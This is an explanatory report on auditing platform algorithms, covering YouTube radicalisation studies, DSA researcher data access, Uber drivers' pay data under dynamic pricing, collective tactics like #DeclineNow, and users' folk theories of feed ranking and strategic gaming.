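1. Four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each.
2. The control bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three, the counterfactual bots, let YouTube choose. One always took the up-next video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
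4. The researchers compared how partisan the 60 later videos were.

They defined the viewer's preference as a difference:

*preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of a counterfactual bot's videos*

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical far-right viewer. On the study's scale, 0 is the average, positive scores lean right, and a video scoring 0.16 or higher counts as far right.

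| Bot | Average score of later videos | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Control (the viewer's own choices) | 0.20 | – |
| Up next | 0.08 | 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.12 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Random from homepage | 0.05 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |

Comparing the top row with the lower three shows that this viewer watched more partisan videos than YouTube would have chosen. An ordinary audit would contain only the lower three rows, from which we might conclude that YouTube recommends right-leaning videos to this viewer. If we had only the person's browsing record, which is the top row, we might conclude that YouTube had led them to the far right. If the up-next bot had scored 0.25, the difference would have been −0.05, meaning that YouTube would have chosen more partisan videos than the viewer did.

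The real results followed the pattern in the table. For people who watched centrist news, the four bots ended up with similar videos. For far-right viewers, the counterfactual bots watched less partisan videos than the control bot, and the gap was widest for those who watched the most far-right content. The results for far-left viewers were much the same.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching videos from a centrist's history. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

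Calling the difference "preference" overstates what the subtraction can show, because real people chose their later videos partly from YouTube's own recommendations. Someone who always picks the most extreme of 20 suggestions is using the recommender to find extreme videos, yet the method attributes the whole gap to that person's taste. The bots took the top suggestion or a random one, so they never chose in this way. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the recommender alone would not have led these viewers to more extreme videos than the ones they watched, but much weaker evidence about what they would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations.

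The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers could not rule out that YouTube would respond differently at normal speed. The researchers scored whole channels instead of single videos, which hides differences between videos on the same channel.

### Why the answers differ

The studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions. Haroon and colleagues also found that recommendations were milder than the videos their accounts had watched. They measured this with a slope that would be 1 if recommendations fully matched the training videos and 0 if they were unrelated to them. The slope was 0.58 for the top homepage recommendation and 0.36 for the top eight. Haroon and colleagues based their warning on the number of accounts that encountered at least one problematic channel, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared average partisanship.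 A recommender can lower average partisanship and still occasionally suggest a conspiracy channel to someone who has never seen one. Judging by Chen and colleagues' figures, few people without a subscription followed such suggestions in 2020.

YouTube's engineers could have learned some of this from the model alone. They could have given it altered viewing histories to measure how quickly a viewer's past stops affecting its recommendations and to repeat the audit without test accounts. But they could not have learned from it who seeks out extremist channels. The model also plays no part when a viewer follows a link from another site.

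### Putting users inside the audit

None of these studies changed what real viewers saw. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, argue that auditors should change what users see, because users and algorithms change each other. In a sociotechnical audit, researchers test a system's outputs and experiment on its users. The browser extension that reordered hostile posts on X also intervened between the platform and its users.

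Lam and colleagues tried the method on targeted advertising, with 244 paid participants and a browser tool called Intervenr. In the first week, the tool recorded the advertisements each person received. In the second, the researchers paired participants at random and swapped all their advertisements, so that each person saw the ones meant for their partner. Participants answered questions about a selection of advertisements after each week.

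Advertisements targeted at people did better with them than advertisements targeted at their partner on every measure, including interest, clicks and recognition, which supports the case for targeting. But the partner's advertisements did better after a week of exposure than before, so some of the apparent benefit of targeting may come from repetition. A week is a short time, and repetition would improve recognition even if nobody liked the advertisement any better.

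A similar swap of YouTube recommendations could show whether viewers get used to a different mix of videos. Researchers would first have to decide whether it is ethical to show extremist videos to people who would not otherwise see them. In some settings, such an experiment cannot be run. Lam and colleagues point out, for example, that journalists who audited a risk score for bail and sentencing could not have asked judges to rule with a range of algorithms.

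### Do the findings still hold?

Chen and colleagues' data are from 2020, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes later experiments on YouTube that point in a similar direction. But these experiments tested only short exposure, so they cannot show what happens over months or years.

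Newer audits have largely turned to other questions. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examines how YouTube prioritises colonial content, using test accounts on computers in Kyrgyzstan with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. The researchers recorded search results, autoplay, the homepage and the sidebar, and used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) examines advertising to minors on TikTok, and warns that audits may be hard to reproduce and that their results may soon be out of date. Neither study repeats the earlier tests for extreme recommendations, so the earlier findings are better evidence about YouTube in the early 2020s than about its present system.

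### Asking the platforms for data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data from very large platforms and search engines, including YouTube. Both are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections.

Under Article 40(12), researchers can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public. According to European Commission guidance (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only what they need. Researchers at non-profit organisations can also apply, according to *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide by the Romanian regulator ANCOM.

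Article 40(4) covers data that is not public. Only "vetted researchers" can use it, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides who qualifies. For 15 of the 25 designated services, that is Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Platforms should publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request unlisted data. Platforms must document the data and may supply it through a secure computing environment, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* from HAKOM, the Croatian regulator.

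The second route had a slow start. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application made on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The team requested TikTok data, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines, to study paid political content, which they had begun studying after Romania's 2024 presidential election. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria. The team had not proved that they qualified as researchers, because they had sent documents in a language that was not official in Ireland.

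Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers and security officers from the start. They also expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing the data, which would make the results hard for others to check.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were assessing them. The roundtable was meant to help launch the first data requests, so this route had probably produced little research by then. Enforcement had gone further on public data, where the Commission had fined X and accepted commitments from AliExpress.

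A successful request to YouTube might show what it had recommended to people before they subscribed to an extremist channel, which none of the three studies could establish. But the request would concern risks in Europe, while Chen and Hosseinmardi and their colleagues studied American viewers. People can also collect their own records without waiting for a regulator, as ride-hailing drivers have done to investigate how an algorithm sets their pay.

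## Ride-hailing drivers and the pay algorithm

Uber and Lyft use software for much of the work that a dispatcher or shift manager does elsewhere. The software picks a driver for each passenger, sets the fare and records how often each driver accepts trips. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) named this arrangement algorithmic management in *Working with Machines*. The companies keep the details secret, but drivers have a strong reason to work them out, because a wrong guess wastes their fuel and time.

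### What drivers worked out for themselves

Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities and 12 passengers, and read 128 posts from drivers' online forums. The companies told drivers little more than that the closest car gets the request. Drivers used this rule to avoid competing for passengers, by watching the map and keeping away from each other. Drivers who wanted a break without going offline and losing an hourly bonus parked among other drivers' cars, where they were unlikely to get a request.

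One Lyft driver knew that the longer a driver waited, the wider the area the software searched for passengers. He switched the app off and on at traffic lights to keep his search area small. Drivers who did not know how the search worked thought they got distant requests because of a fault, or because the app gave priority to drivers with better ratings. They could refuse such a trip and damage their acceptance rate, or make a long drive that might not pay.

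Surge pricing, which raises fares where passengers outnumber available cars, was harder to exploit. The app shows surging areas in colour to attract drivers, but more than half of the drivers interviewed ignored the colours, partly because they could change within seconds. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, found further reasons to ignore surges in nine months of posts on five forums and interviews with seven drivers. The surge price depends on where the passenger is, so a driver waiting in an area at 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request from the next area at 1.5 times. Drivers who converged on a surging area could also end the shortage behind the surge. Experienced drivers advised newcomers not to chase surges.

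Drivers also had to accept trips without seeing the destination. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver at most $3.20 before expenses.

Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than those who don't. The posts still show the limits of what drivers can learn from each other. When one driver asked how to improve a rating of 4.63, the question drew about 50 comments within two hours, many with practical advice. Lee and colleagues report that questions about dispatch and surge pricing mostly drew sympathy and jokes, because nobody on the forum had the information to answer them.

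### How drivers obtained their records

A later group of drivers in the United Kingdom got much better information by pooling the records Uber held on them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used these records to study a change in how Uber sets pay. At first, British fares depended on a trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed 20%, later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and across the whole country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, depending on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber no longer shows drivers what passengers paid, and it forbids drivers to ask.

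People in the UK and the EU can make a data subject access request, which requires an organisation to give them a copy of the personal data it holds on them. Unlike a researcher's application under the Digital Services Act, the request doesn't need a regulator's approval.

1. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that represents gig workers, to make requests on their behalf.
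2. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files for each driver, most of them tables from different parts of its systems.
3. The researchers worked in the organisation's offices to find out what the tables meant, and checked their reading with drivers and against weekly earnings statements.
4. They removed names and other identifying details before analysing the data on their own computers.
5. They matched payments to trips by time, because the payment records carried no trip number.

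The resulting data covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers depended on what data Uber chose to store and how Uber labelled them. In February 2022 the field that had contained the passenger's fare began to contain something else, and it apparently went back to containing the fare a year later. The study therefore has no figures for Uber's share of fares in the year before dynamic pricing.

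Drivers also helped decide what to measure. At a session with 15 of them, several complained of long unpaid waits, so the researchers measured waiting time. One driver suspected that the software ignored people who had just refused a trip, and the researchers added acceptance rates to the analysis.

### The measures, worked out for one shift

In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld an Employment Tribunal's view that Uber drivers are working while they are logged in and available, as well as during trips. Uber still counts drivers as working, and pays them, only from the moment they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger.

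Suppose a driver is logged in for ten hours. She spends four hours carrying passengers, two driving to pickups and four waiting. Her passengers pay £240 in total, and she receives £180.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take rate | Uber's share of the fares | (240 − 180) / 240 | 25% |
| Utilisation | Share of logged-in time spent on a job | (4 + 2) / 10 | 60% |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | Pay per hour on a job | 180 / 6 | £30 |
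| Hourly pay, Tribunal's definition | Pay per logged-in hour | 180 / 10 | £18 |

The two hourly figures are linked, since £30 × 0.6 = £18. If Uber recruits more drivers and this driver has to stay out for 12 hours to get the same trips, her hourly pay falls to £15 on the Tribunal's definition but remains £30 on Uber's.

### Before and after dynamic pricing

Real pay moved in much the same way. The pay figures in the next table are averages before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs, and Binns and colleagues adjusted them for inflation. The last row is the second row divided by the first, which only approximates utilisation because it combines averages.

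| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Hourly pay, Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Implied utilisation | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

Most of the loss therefore came from waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Anyone who used only Uber's definition would have seen a small dip.

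Uber's take rate still averaged 25% across trips, but the median was 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It also tended to keep a larger share of expensive trips. Three invented trips show how this affects an average.

| Passenger's fare | Take rate | Uber receives |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | 35% | £14.00 |
| £10 | 29% | £2.90 |
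| £10 | 11% | £1.10 |

The mean of the three take rates is 25% and the median is 29%, but Uber receives £18 of the £60, or 30%. Uber's share of the money can therefore grow while the average take rate stays stable. Between March 2023 and October 2024, Uber earned £11.70 per hour of trip time after paying drivers but before its other costs, up from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, rising prices explain part of the 38% increase.

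An Uber spokesman had already responded to press reports that the company's cut could reach 47%, saying that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the take rate had been stable for years. Binns and colleagues point out that their mean supports the spokesman's account, but their other figures show why drivers could still have reason to complain. Around the start of 2025, Uber began to show drivers a weekly average, but it deducts passenger discounts and fees owed to third parties from its own share, so its figures are not directly comparable with the researchers'.

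Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before the change and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay for the 114, on the Tribunal's definition, fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than in the whole sample, which is consistent with the 14% above only if the figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation. They also plotted pay separately for drivers whose pay rose and drivers whose pay fell, and found that the gap between the two groups widened after February 2023. This is weak evidence of growing inequality, because people sorted by whether their pay rose or fell will move apart on any such graph.

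### Did pay become unpredictable?

Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they could no longer judge what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained regression models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and used the models to predict pay in another year. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

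A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but a model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful. Their other results fit this conclusion less well. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. Neither should have scored so well if the old patterns had stopped working. The score of −54 could also come from an unstable model, or from a data field whose meaning changed, as the fare field's did.

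Pay under the new system follows a pattern. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on trips from 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the pattern if Uber doesn't change it for long enough.

### How far to trust the comparison

The 258 drivers are a small share of the roughly 100,000 in the UK. They volunteered through an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, so drivers with grievances were probably more likely to sign up. The volunteers were still fairly similar to other drivers in age and sex, though somewhat younger.

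A larger problem is that the study compares one period with another and has no group of drivers unaffected by dynamic pricing. Virginia's sentencing study could compare eligible defendants with ineligible ones over the same years. In the drivers' case, passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may all have changed in the same months as the pricing. One driver at the session spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road, and recruitment on that scale would lengthen drivers' waits even under the old fares. Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effects of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting and predictability from the effects of these other changes. They can be more confident that dynamic pricing explains the varying take rate, because a fixed commission would keep the rate constant.

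Uber could make a stronger study possible by publishing the date each city switched. Researchers could then compare drivers in cities that had switched with drivers in cities that had not yet done so.

### Logging off and declining together

Some drivers have tried to change the pay the algorithm sets, as well as measure it. Uber drivers have agreed to log out of the app at the same time, so that the software registers a shortage and raises fares, and then to log back in. In the report's notation, they change the input *x*, which includes the number of available cars. The tactic requires a group because one driver logging out makes no noticeable difference. Members also have a reason to cheat, since anyone who stays online while the others are out gets the higher fares first.

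Food couriers used a similar tactic. In 2019, two drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver refused an order, the app seemed to offer it to another driver for slightly more, often about 25 cents. In Facebook groups, they urged other drivers to refuse any order under $7. A driver who refuses an order can earn more from it only if it comes back, so the plan depends on many drivers refusing. The number of people who take part matters much more here than when individual users game an algorithm.

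### How many people does it take?

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to influence a model that learns from its members' data. Suppose a company trains a model to label freelancers' résumés by skill. Some share of the freelancers agree to put the same unusual mark in their résumés and to attach the label they want. The more often the trained model gives that label to résumés with the mark, the more successful the group is.

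If the model always picks the most likely label, then

*success ≥ 1 − Δ·ξ·(1 − α)/α*

Here ξ (xi) is the largest share of ordinary résumés that already carry the mark, and Δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly those résumés can favour a different label. For résumés with the mark, the model effectively predicts the label most common among them. The collective contributes a share α of all résumés, and everyone else contributes at most (1 − α)·ξ with the mark, so even a small collective can outnumber the rest if the mark is rare.

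Suppose 0.5% of freelancers take part, the mark occurs in one ordinary résumé in 10,000, and Δ has its worst value, 1. Then

*success ≥ 1 − 0.0001 × 0.995/0.005 = 0.98*

The group succeeds at least 98% of the time. That guarantee would fall to 80% if the mark were ten times as common, and to 90% if only 0.1% took part and the mark stayed rare.

The researchers tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform by training a language model more than 2,000 times. When they altered both the text and the label of each résumé, they achieved near-perfect success with fewer than 100 altered résumés. When they could alter only the text, they needed a few hundred.

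The experiment shows that a model can be influenced in this way, but not that workers can organise to do it. The researchers changed the résumés themselves, so they did not have to recruit workers or rely on them to follow instructions. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines what happens when members carry out the plan unevenly, and finds that mistakes in the labels do the most harm. An organiser may therefore do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit a larger one. A platform may also face several groups at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) simulates one group trying to promote one class of items while another tries to demote a different class, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calculates bounds for two groups whose aims partly conflict. Drivers who want higher fares and drivers who want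 more trips might easily form two such groups.

### Why #DeclineNow is harder

The bound applies to models that learn from a group's data. If Levy and Kanelopoulos were right about DoorDash, the app follows a fixed rule when a driver refuses an order, so it doesn't learn from refusals. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) presents a separate model for this case. In the model, the app offers an order to a randomly chosen idle driver. Members of the campaign refuse anything below the threshold, and everyone else accepts any price. After each refusal, the app raises the pay by a fixed amount and again chooses an idle driver at random, possibly the same one.

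Take an order that starts at $4 and rises by 25 cents each time. It needs 12 refusals to reach $7. A member gets it only if the first 12 offers and the thirteenth all go to members. If *q* is the share of idle drivers who are members,

*chance that a member gets the order = q¹³*

With nine members among ten idle drivers, the chance is 0.9¹³, or about 25%. The one outsider, who refuses nothing, gets the other 75% of orders, at an average of about $5.14. With only five members, the chance is about one in 8,000.

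The result is very different when drivers are scarce. If almost everyone is busy, each order goes to the one driver who has just become free. A member can refuse it 12 times and then take it at $7. At two deliveries an hour, members would earn $6 an hour more than drivers who accepted every order at $4.

In simulations, the campaign raised average pay across all drivers, but when many drivers were idle, members could earn less than non-members. Sigg and colleagues suggest that drivers could organise themselves into shifts so that fewer wait at the same time. This would help members only if non-members did not take the place of those off shift.

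The gain in average pay follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that every refusal adds money, that no customer gives up because the food is late, and that DoorDash never changes the rule or punishes members who refuse. The researchers took many of their values from a report on drivers' pay and from drivers' own accounts, but they could not find figures for how many orders are available near a driver each hour. The model is therefore more useful for showing when a campaign would struggle than for predicting how much it would raise pay.

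### Did the tactics raise pay?

The documented evidence is limited. Drivers reported that refused orders came back at slightly higher pay, and press reports and earlier studies describe the coordinated log-offs. These accounts make it plausible that drivers sometimes raised the pay for a particular job, but none of the studies discussed here measured hourly pay before and after a campaign. A driver who refuses a $5 order and waits 20 minutes for a $7 one may well earn less that hour.

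One result from Uber is weak evidence against refusing trips. Among the 114 drivers whom Binns and colleagues followed through the change, those whose pay held up tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered. But better offers may have caused the higher acceptance. The drivers were also acting separately, so the result is little guide to what a coordinated refusal would do.

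Drivers could test a campaign's effect on earnings with the method they used to study Uber's pricing. Members and non-members in the same city could request their records for the weeks before and during the campaign, and compare their earnings per logged-in hour.

### What the model's weights would show

An engineer with access to Uber's pricing model and its inputs could answer some questions that drivers cannot. Uber's chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the company was directing trips to drivers partly based on "behavioral patterns that they're showing us". The engineer could take one trip, change only the driver's history of accepting low offers, and see whether the pay offered changed. Drivers cannot run this test from their own records, which contain only the offers Uber made. The engineer might also find out why Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares.

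The pricing model's weights would not contain the main cause of the fall in hourly pay, which is waiting time. Waiting time depends on how many drivers Uber recruits and how many log in on a given evening. The model may respond to those numbers, but it does not determine them by itself. An engineer also could not learn from the model whether four hours of waiting count as work, which a tribunal had to decide. If DoorDash published its pay rule, the organisers of #DeclineNow would know whether a refusal adds 25 cents, but not how many other drivers would refuse.

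## How users and creators explain and game ranking systems

Ride-hailing drivers study their app because their pay depends on it. Social media users have less reason to work out how their feed ranks posts, but many still form folk theories about it and act on them. In the mid-2010s researchers began to collect these theories from ordinary Facebook users. Others studied people who earn their living from visibility, such as influencers and search-engine consultants, who adapt their posts or web pages to how they think the ranking works.

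### Showing Facebook users what they had missed

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They used quotas to make the group roughly match the American population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Asking directly about the algorithm would have revealed that there was one, so they introduced the subject in stages.

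1. Participants described how they used Facebook, and said whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed.
2. They opened FeedVis, a tool the researchers had built. It put everything their friends had posted in the past week or less beside the posts Facebook had selected for their feed, and sorted friends by how often their posts got through. Participants described aloud any patterns they noticed.
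3. They moved friends and posts between categories, such as shown and hidden, to get closer to the feed they wanted.
4. Two to six months later, they answered two questions by email, about their satisfaction with the feed and any changes in how they used Facebook.

The researchers then coded the interviews, labelling each statement by what it was about. Two of them created labels as they read the material line by line, and revised the labels until they agreed. Then they looked for links between the labels. One participant said that "if you don't interact with people you won't see their posts", and sometimes ignored people on purpose for that reason. The remark could be labelled as a belief about interaction, and the habit as a tactic. Coding lets researchers count how many people held a belief, but the counts depend on where they draw the boundaries between labels.

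French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected beliefs on a much larger scale. They asked 3,375 people for metaphors that described how they understood Facebook's and Twitter's feeds. In a second study, with 1,547 people, they grouped the metaphors using factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together. A survey this large can show which beliefs are common, but researchers can't use it to ask a respondent what they meant.

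Of the 40 participants in the Facebook study, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. They expected Sarah's post to appear. If they missed a friend's news, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The percentage is imprecise, since even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

A survey by Rader and Gray from the same year seems to contradict the finding by Eslami and colleagues. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) reports that 75% of the survey's 464 respondents did not think they were seeing everything their friends posted. But people who thought they missed posts because of their own scrolling might give that answer too, so the survey may have counted some people as aware whom Eslami and colleagues would have called unaware.

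Years of membership and number of friends made no clear difference to awareness of the filter, but active use did. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned that Facebook showed them how many people each of their posts had reached. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with a feed to discover the algorithm unaided. Awareness could also lead to active use, since someone who already suspects a filter has more reason to look through the settings.

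Before they saw FeedVis, some participants attributed gaps in their feeds to their friends' behaviour. Seven thought that friends whose posts Facebook had hidden did not post. One woman had never seen anything from a particular friend and assumed they weren't close. An engineer with access to the ranking system could have listed every post it hid from her, but not what she concluded about the friendship.

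The hidden posts frustrated or angered 19 of the 40 participants. But when participants could rearrange their friends and posts, they moved 43% of the friends and only 17% of the posts, and more than half came to appreciate the filter. Much of what it hid was birthday wishes and other exchanges between friends that didn't involve the participants.

### Ten theories and what people did with them

A later paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, set out the ten theories. The table lists seven, as described in Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. The last column adds what someone who held each theory could do about it.

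| Theory | Belief | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | You see more of the friends you interact with | Like a friend's posts, or deliberately ignore them |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people | Like or comment on your own posts |
| Control panel | Your settings and the posts you hide decide what appears | Hide a topic, or sort by most recent |
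| Format | Plain text reaches more people than photos or videos | Leave out the picture |
| Original content | Your own photo spreads further than one you share | Upload photos of your own |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything and nobody can understand it | None |
| Randomness | Facebook shows a random share of each friend's posts | None |

When the researchers asked how they would change their feeds, participants used only the personal engagement and control panel theories. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of anything to do.

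People's theories of how a system works can be useful even when they are wrong. In a 1986 study of home heating, described in Quartz, some people thought a thermostat worked like a tap, with heat flowing faster the further they turned it. They were wrong, but in some cases they used less energy than people with a more accurate theory. Similarly, someone who likes a cousin's photos to keep seeing them may succeed without knowing anything else about how Facebook ranks posts.

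Thirty of the 40 participants answered the follow-up email. Eslami and colleagues report that 83% of them had changed how they used Facebook, but also mention nine people who had changed nothing, which would make the figure 70%. Thirteen had used feed settings for the first time. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends. Some had become more careful with likes, and others liked more posts to keep seeing a friend's posts. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

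These changes are self-reported, and without a control group we can't tell what people would have done had they not used FeedVis. The ten who did not reply may also have had less to report. If none of them changed anything, the share who did would be between 53% and 63% of the original group, which is still a large response to one laboratory visit.

### Beliefs that end up in the data

Bucher found her participants by spending nine months searching Twitter for complaints and remarks about Facebook's algorithm. She contacted 47 people, and 25 answered her questions by email. All of them already knew about the algorithm and had felt strongly enough to post about it, so the sample cannot show how common such awareness was, but it is better evidence of what people do once they are aware.

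Michael, an independent musician, believed that a post would drop in people's feeds if it got no likes or comments within about ten minutes. He chose the day and wording of his posts accordingly, but the announcement of his new album brought 35 plays and no downloads. Nora, a student, allowed a post five minutes to get a response and avoided posting on Fridays. Kate, who ran a page for parents in her neighbourhood, used several pictures instead of one to reach more people, although the format theory implied she should use none. Lucas deliberately liked and commented on posts his friends cared about, because he expected this to put those posts in more people's feeds.

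Bucher calls these ways of thinking about algorithms, and what they lead people to do, the algorithmic imaginary. She insists that the term is not just another name for a false belief. A mistaken belief that changes what people post and click can also change the system, as with the dating site Seaver described. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they thought Facebook ranked commercial keywords higher. Even if the teenagers were wrong, Facebook's records now contained more posts with product names.

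Nora's rule about Fridays can illustrate how a false belief might become true. Suppose that the day of the week makes no difference. A good post gets 20 likes, an ordinary post gets 5, and half the posts on any day are good, so the average is

*0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 likes*

Now a rumour spreads that Facebook buries Friday posts. People save their good posts for other days, and only a tenth of Friday's posts are good. Friday's average falls to

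*0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 likes*

A model that predicts likes partly from the day of the week will learn to predict fewer likes for Friday posts and rank them lower, which makes the rumour correct. An engineer who examined the model would find that it scores posts lower on Fridays, and that changing the day in the input changes the score. But nothing inside the model would show that the pattern began with a rumour. To find that out, someone would have to ask the users, or publish similar posts on randomly chosen days and compare the results.

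Bucher argues that this feedback happens but did not measure it, and it could be very small on a real platform. One person's odd habit has almost no effect among millions of others. A noticeable effect becomes plausible when many people hold the same belief and act on it in the same way, which is more likely among people who discuss the algorithm with each other.

### Influencers, gossip and search consultants

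Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, analysed online discussions among Instagram influencers. She compares their pursuit of influence to a game whose rules are encoded in the algorithms. The influencers had to interpret both the rules and the game itself, and they drew on ideas about authenticity and entrepreneurship already current in their communities. Two influencers may therefore agree on what Instagram rewards but disagree on whether doing it is acceptable. Cotter concludes from these interpretations that algorithms structure what users do without determining it by themselves.

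The influencers were talking to each other and not to a researcher, so Cotter's questions could not have influenced what they said. But people who compete for the same audience may keep their best methods to themselves. Their methods can also change for reasons unrelated to the software. *Strategic visibility in precarious times* (2026) reports that ethnoreligious creators on Instagram adjust their strategies to political events offline.

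In *Managing visibility on YouTube through algorithmic gossip* (2019), a study of beauty vloggers, Sophie Bishop introduced the term "algorithmic gossip" for the theories and strategies that creators share in the hope of steadier visibility and income. Gossip lets people pool observations that none of them could have made alone, but it also makes their agreement less informative. Agreement among 20 creators that longer videos do better is good evidence if each noticed it independently, but it amounts to only one observation if 19 of them heard it from the first. A shared error also pushes everyone's behaviour in the same direction, which the Friday example depends on.

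In search, the same kind of advice has become a profession. Malte Ziewitz did ethnographic research for *Rethinking gaming* (2019) among search engine optimisation consultants, who help websites appear higher in search results. Their clients have good reason to adapt their sites to the ranking, but a search company may penalise a site that adapts too much. Consultants therefore have to judge case by case whether a change is a legitimate improvement or manipulation.

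Calling a tactic gaming assumes that the system's owner clearly did not intend it, but in search the owner's intention is often unclear. Search companies encourage site owners to write clear titles and use the words their readers would search for. Yet repeating those words until the page is hard to read is a standard example of spam. No obvious number of repetitions separates the two, and the company can change where it draws the line. It also has a commercial interest in that decision, so its view is not necessarily fair. The consultants Ziewitz studied had their own interests too, but they dealt with this ambiguity every day.

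Some users write in coded vocabulary, using altered spellings or agreed substitutes for words that they think will cause a platform to remove or demote a post. Some do this to discuss an illness and others to sell something forbidden, but they are all trying to avoid the same filter. A demoted post looks much like one that nobody found interesting, so these users usually don't know whether the filter exists, and the practice can spread even if it has never worked.

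### A formula for gaming

Computer scientists study the same behaviour under the name strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three co-authors. A person with features *x* can change them to *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*. The person knows the rule *f* and chooses the *x′* that gives the highest value of

*f(x′) − c(x, x′)*

In the simplest case, *f* is 1 if the person passes and 0 if not, and the cost is measured on the same scale. A person then changes only if passing costs less than 1.

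Suppose a video site wants to promote good channels. It has noticed that good channels tend to post often, so it promotes every channel that posts at least ten videos a month. The table shows four invented creators while the rule is secret and after the site publishes it.

| Creator | Quality | Videos now | Cost of each extra video | Cost of reaching ten | Passes secret rule | Passes published rule |
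|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | Good | 11 | 0.20 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Cook | Good | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Teacher | Good | 8 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No | No |
| Clip reposter | Poor | 4 | 0.10 | 0.60 | No | Yes |

Only the historian qualifies while the rule is secret. After it is published, the cook makes one more video and the reposter makes six, because promotion is worth more to each of them than the extra effort. The teacher was much closer to the threshold than the reposter but doesn't try to reach it, because making two careful videos would take more effort than promotion is worth. The number of videos used to be a sign of quality, but publishing the rule has made it partly a sign of how easily someone can make videos.

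The site could raise the threshold to 15. The reposter would then need 11 extra videos, at a total cost of 1.10, and would give up, as would the cook. The historian would make four more, at a cost of 0.80. This would restore the site's original list, but the historian would be paying for a place that used to be free. The site could instead keep its rule secret, but anyone who heard it through gossip would then have an advantage.

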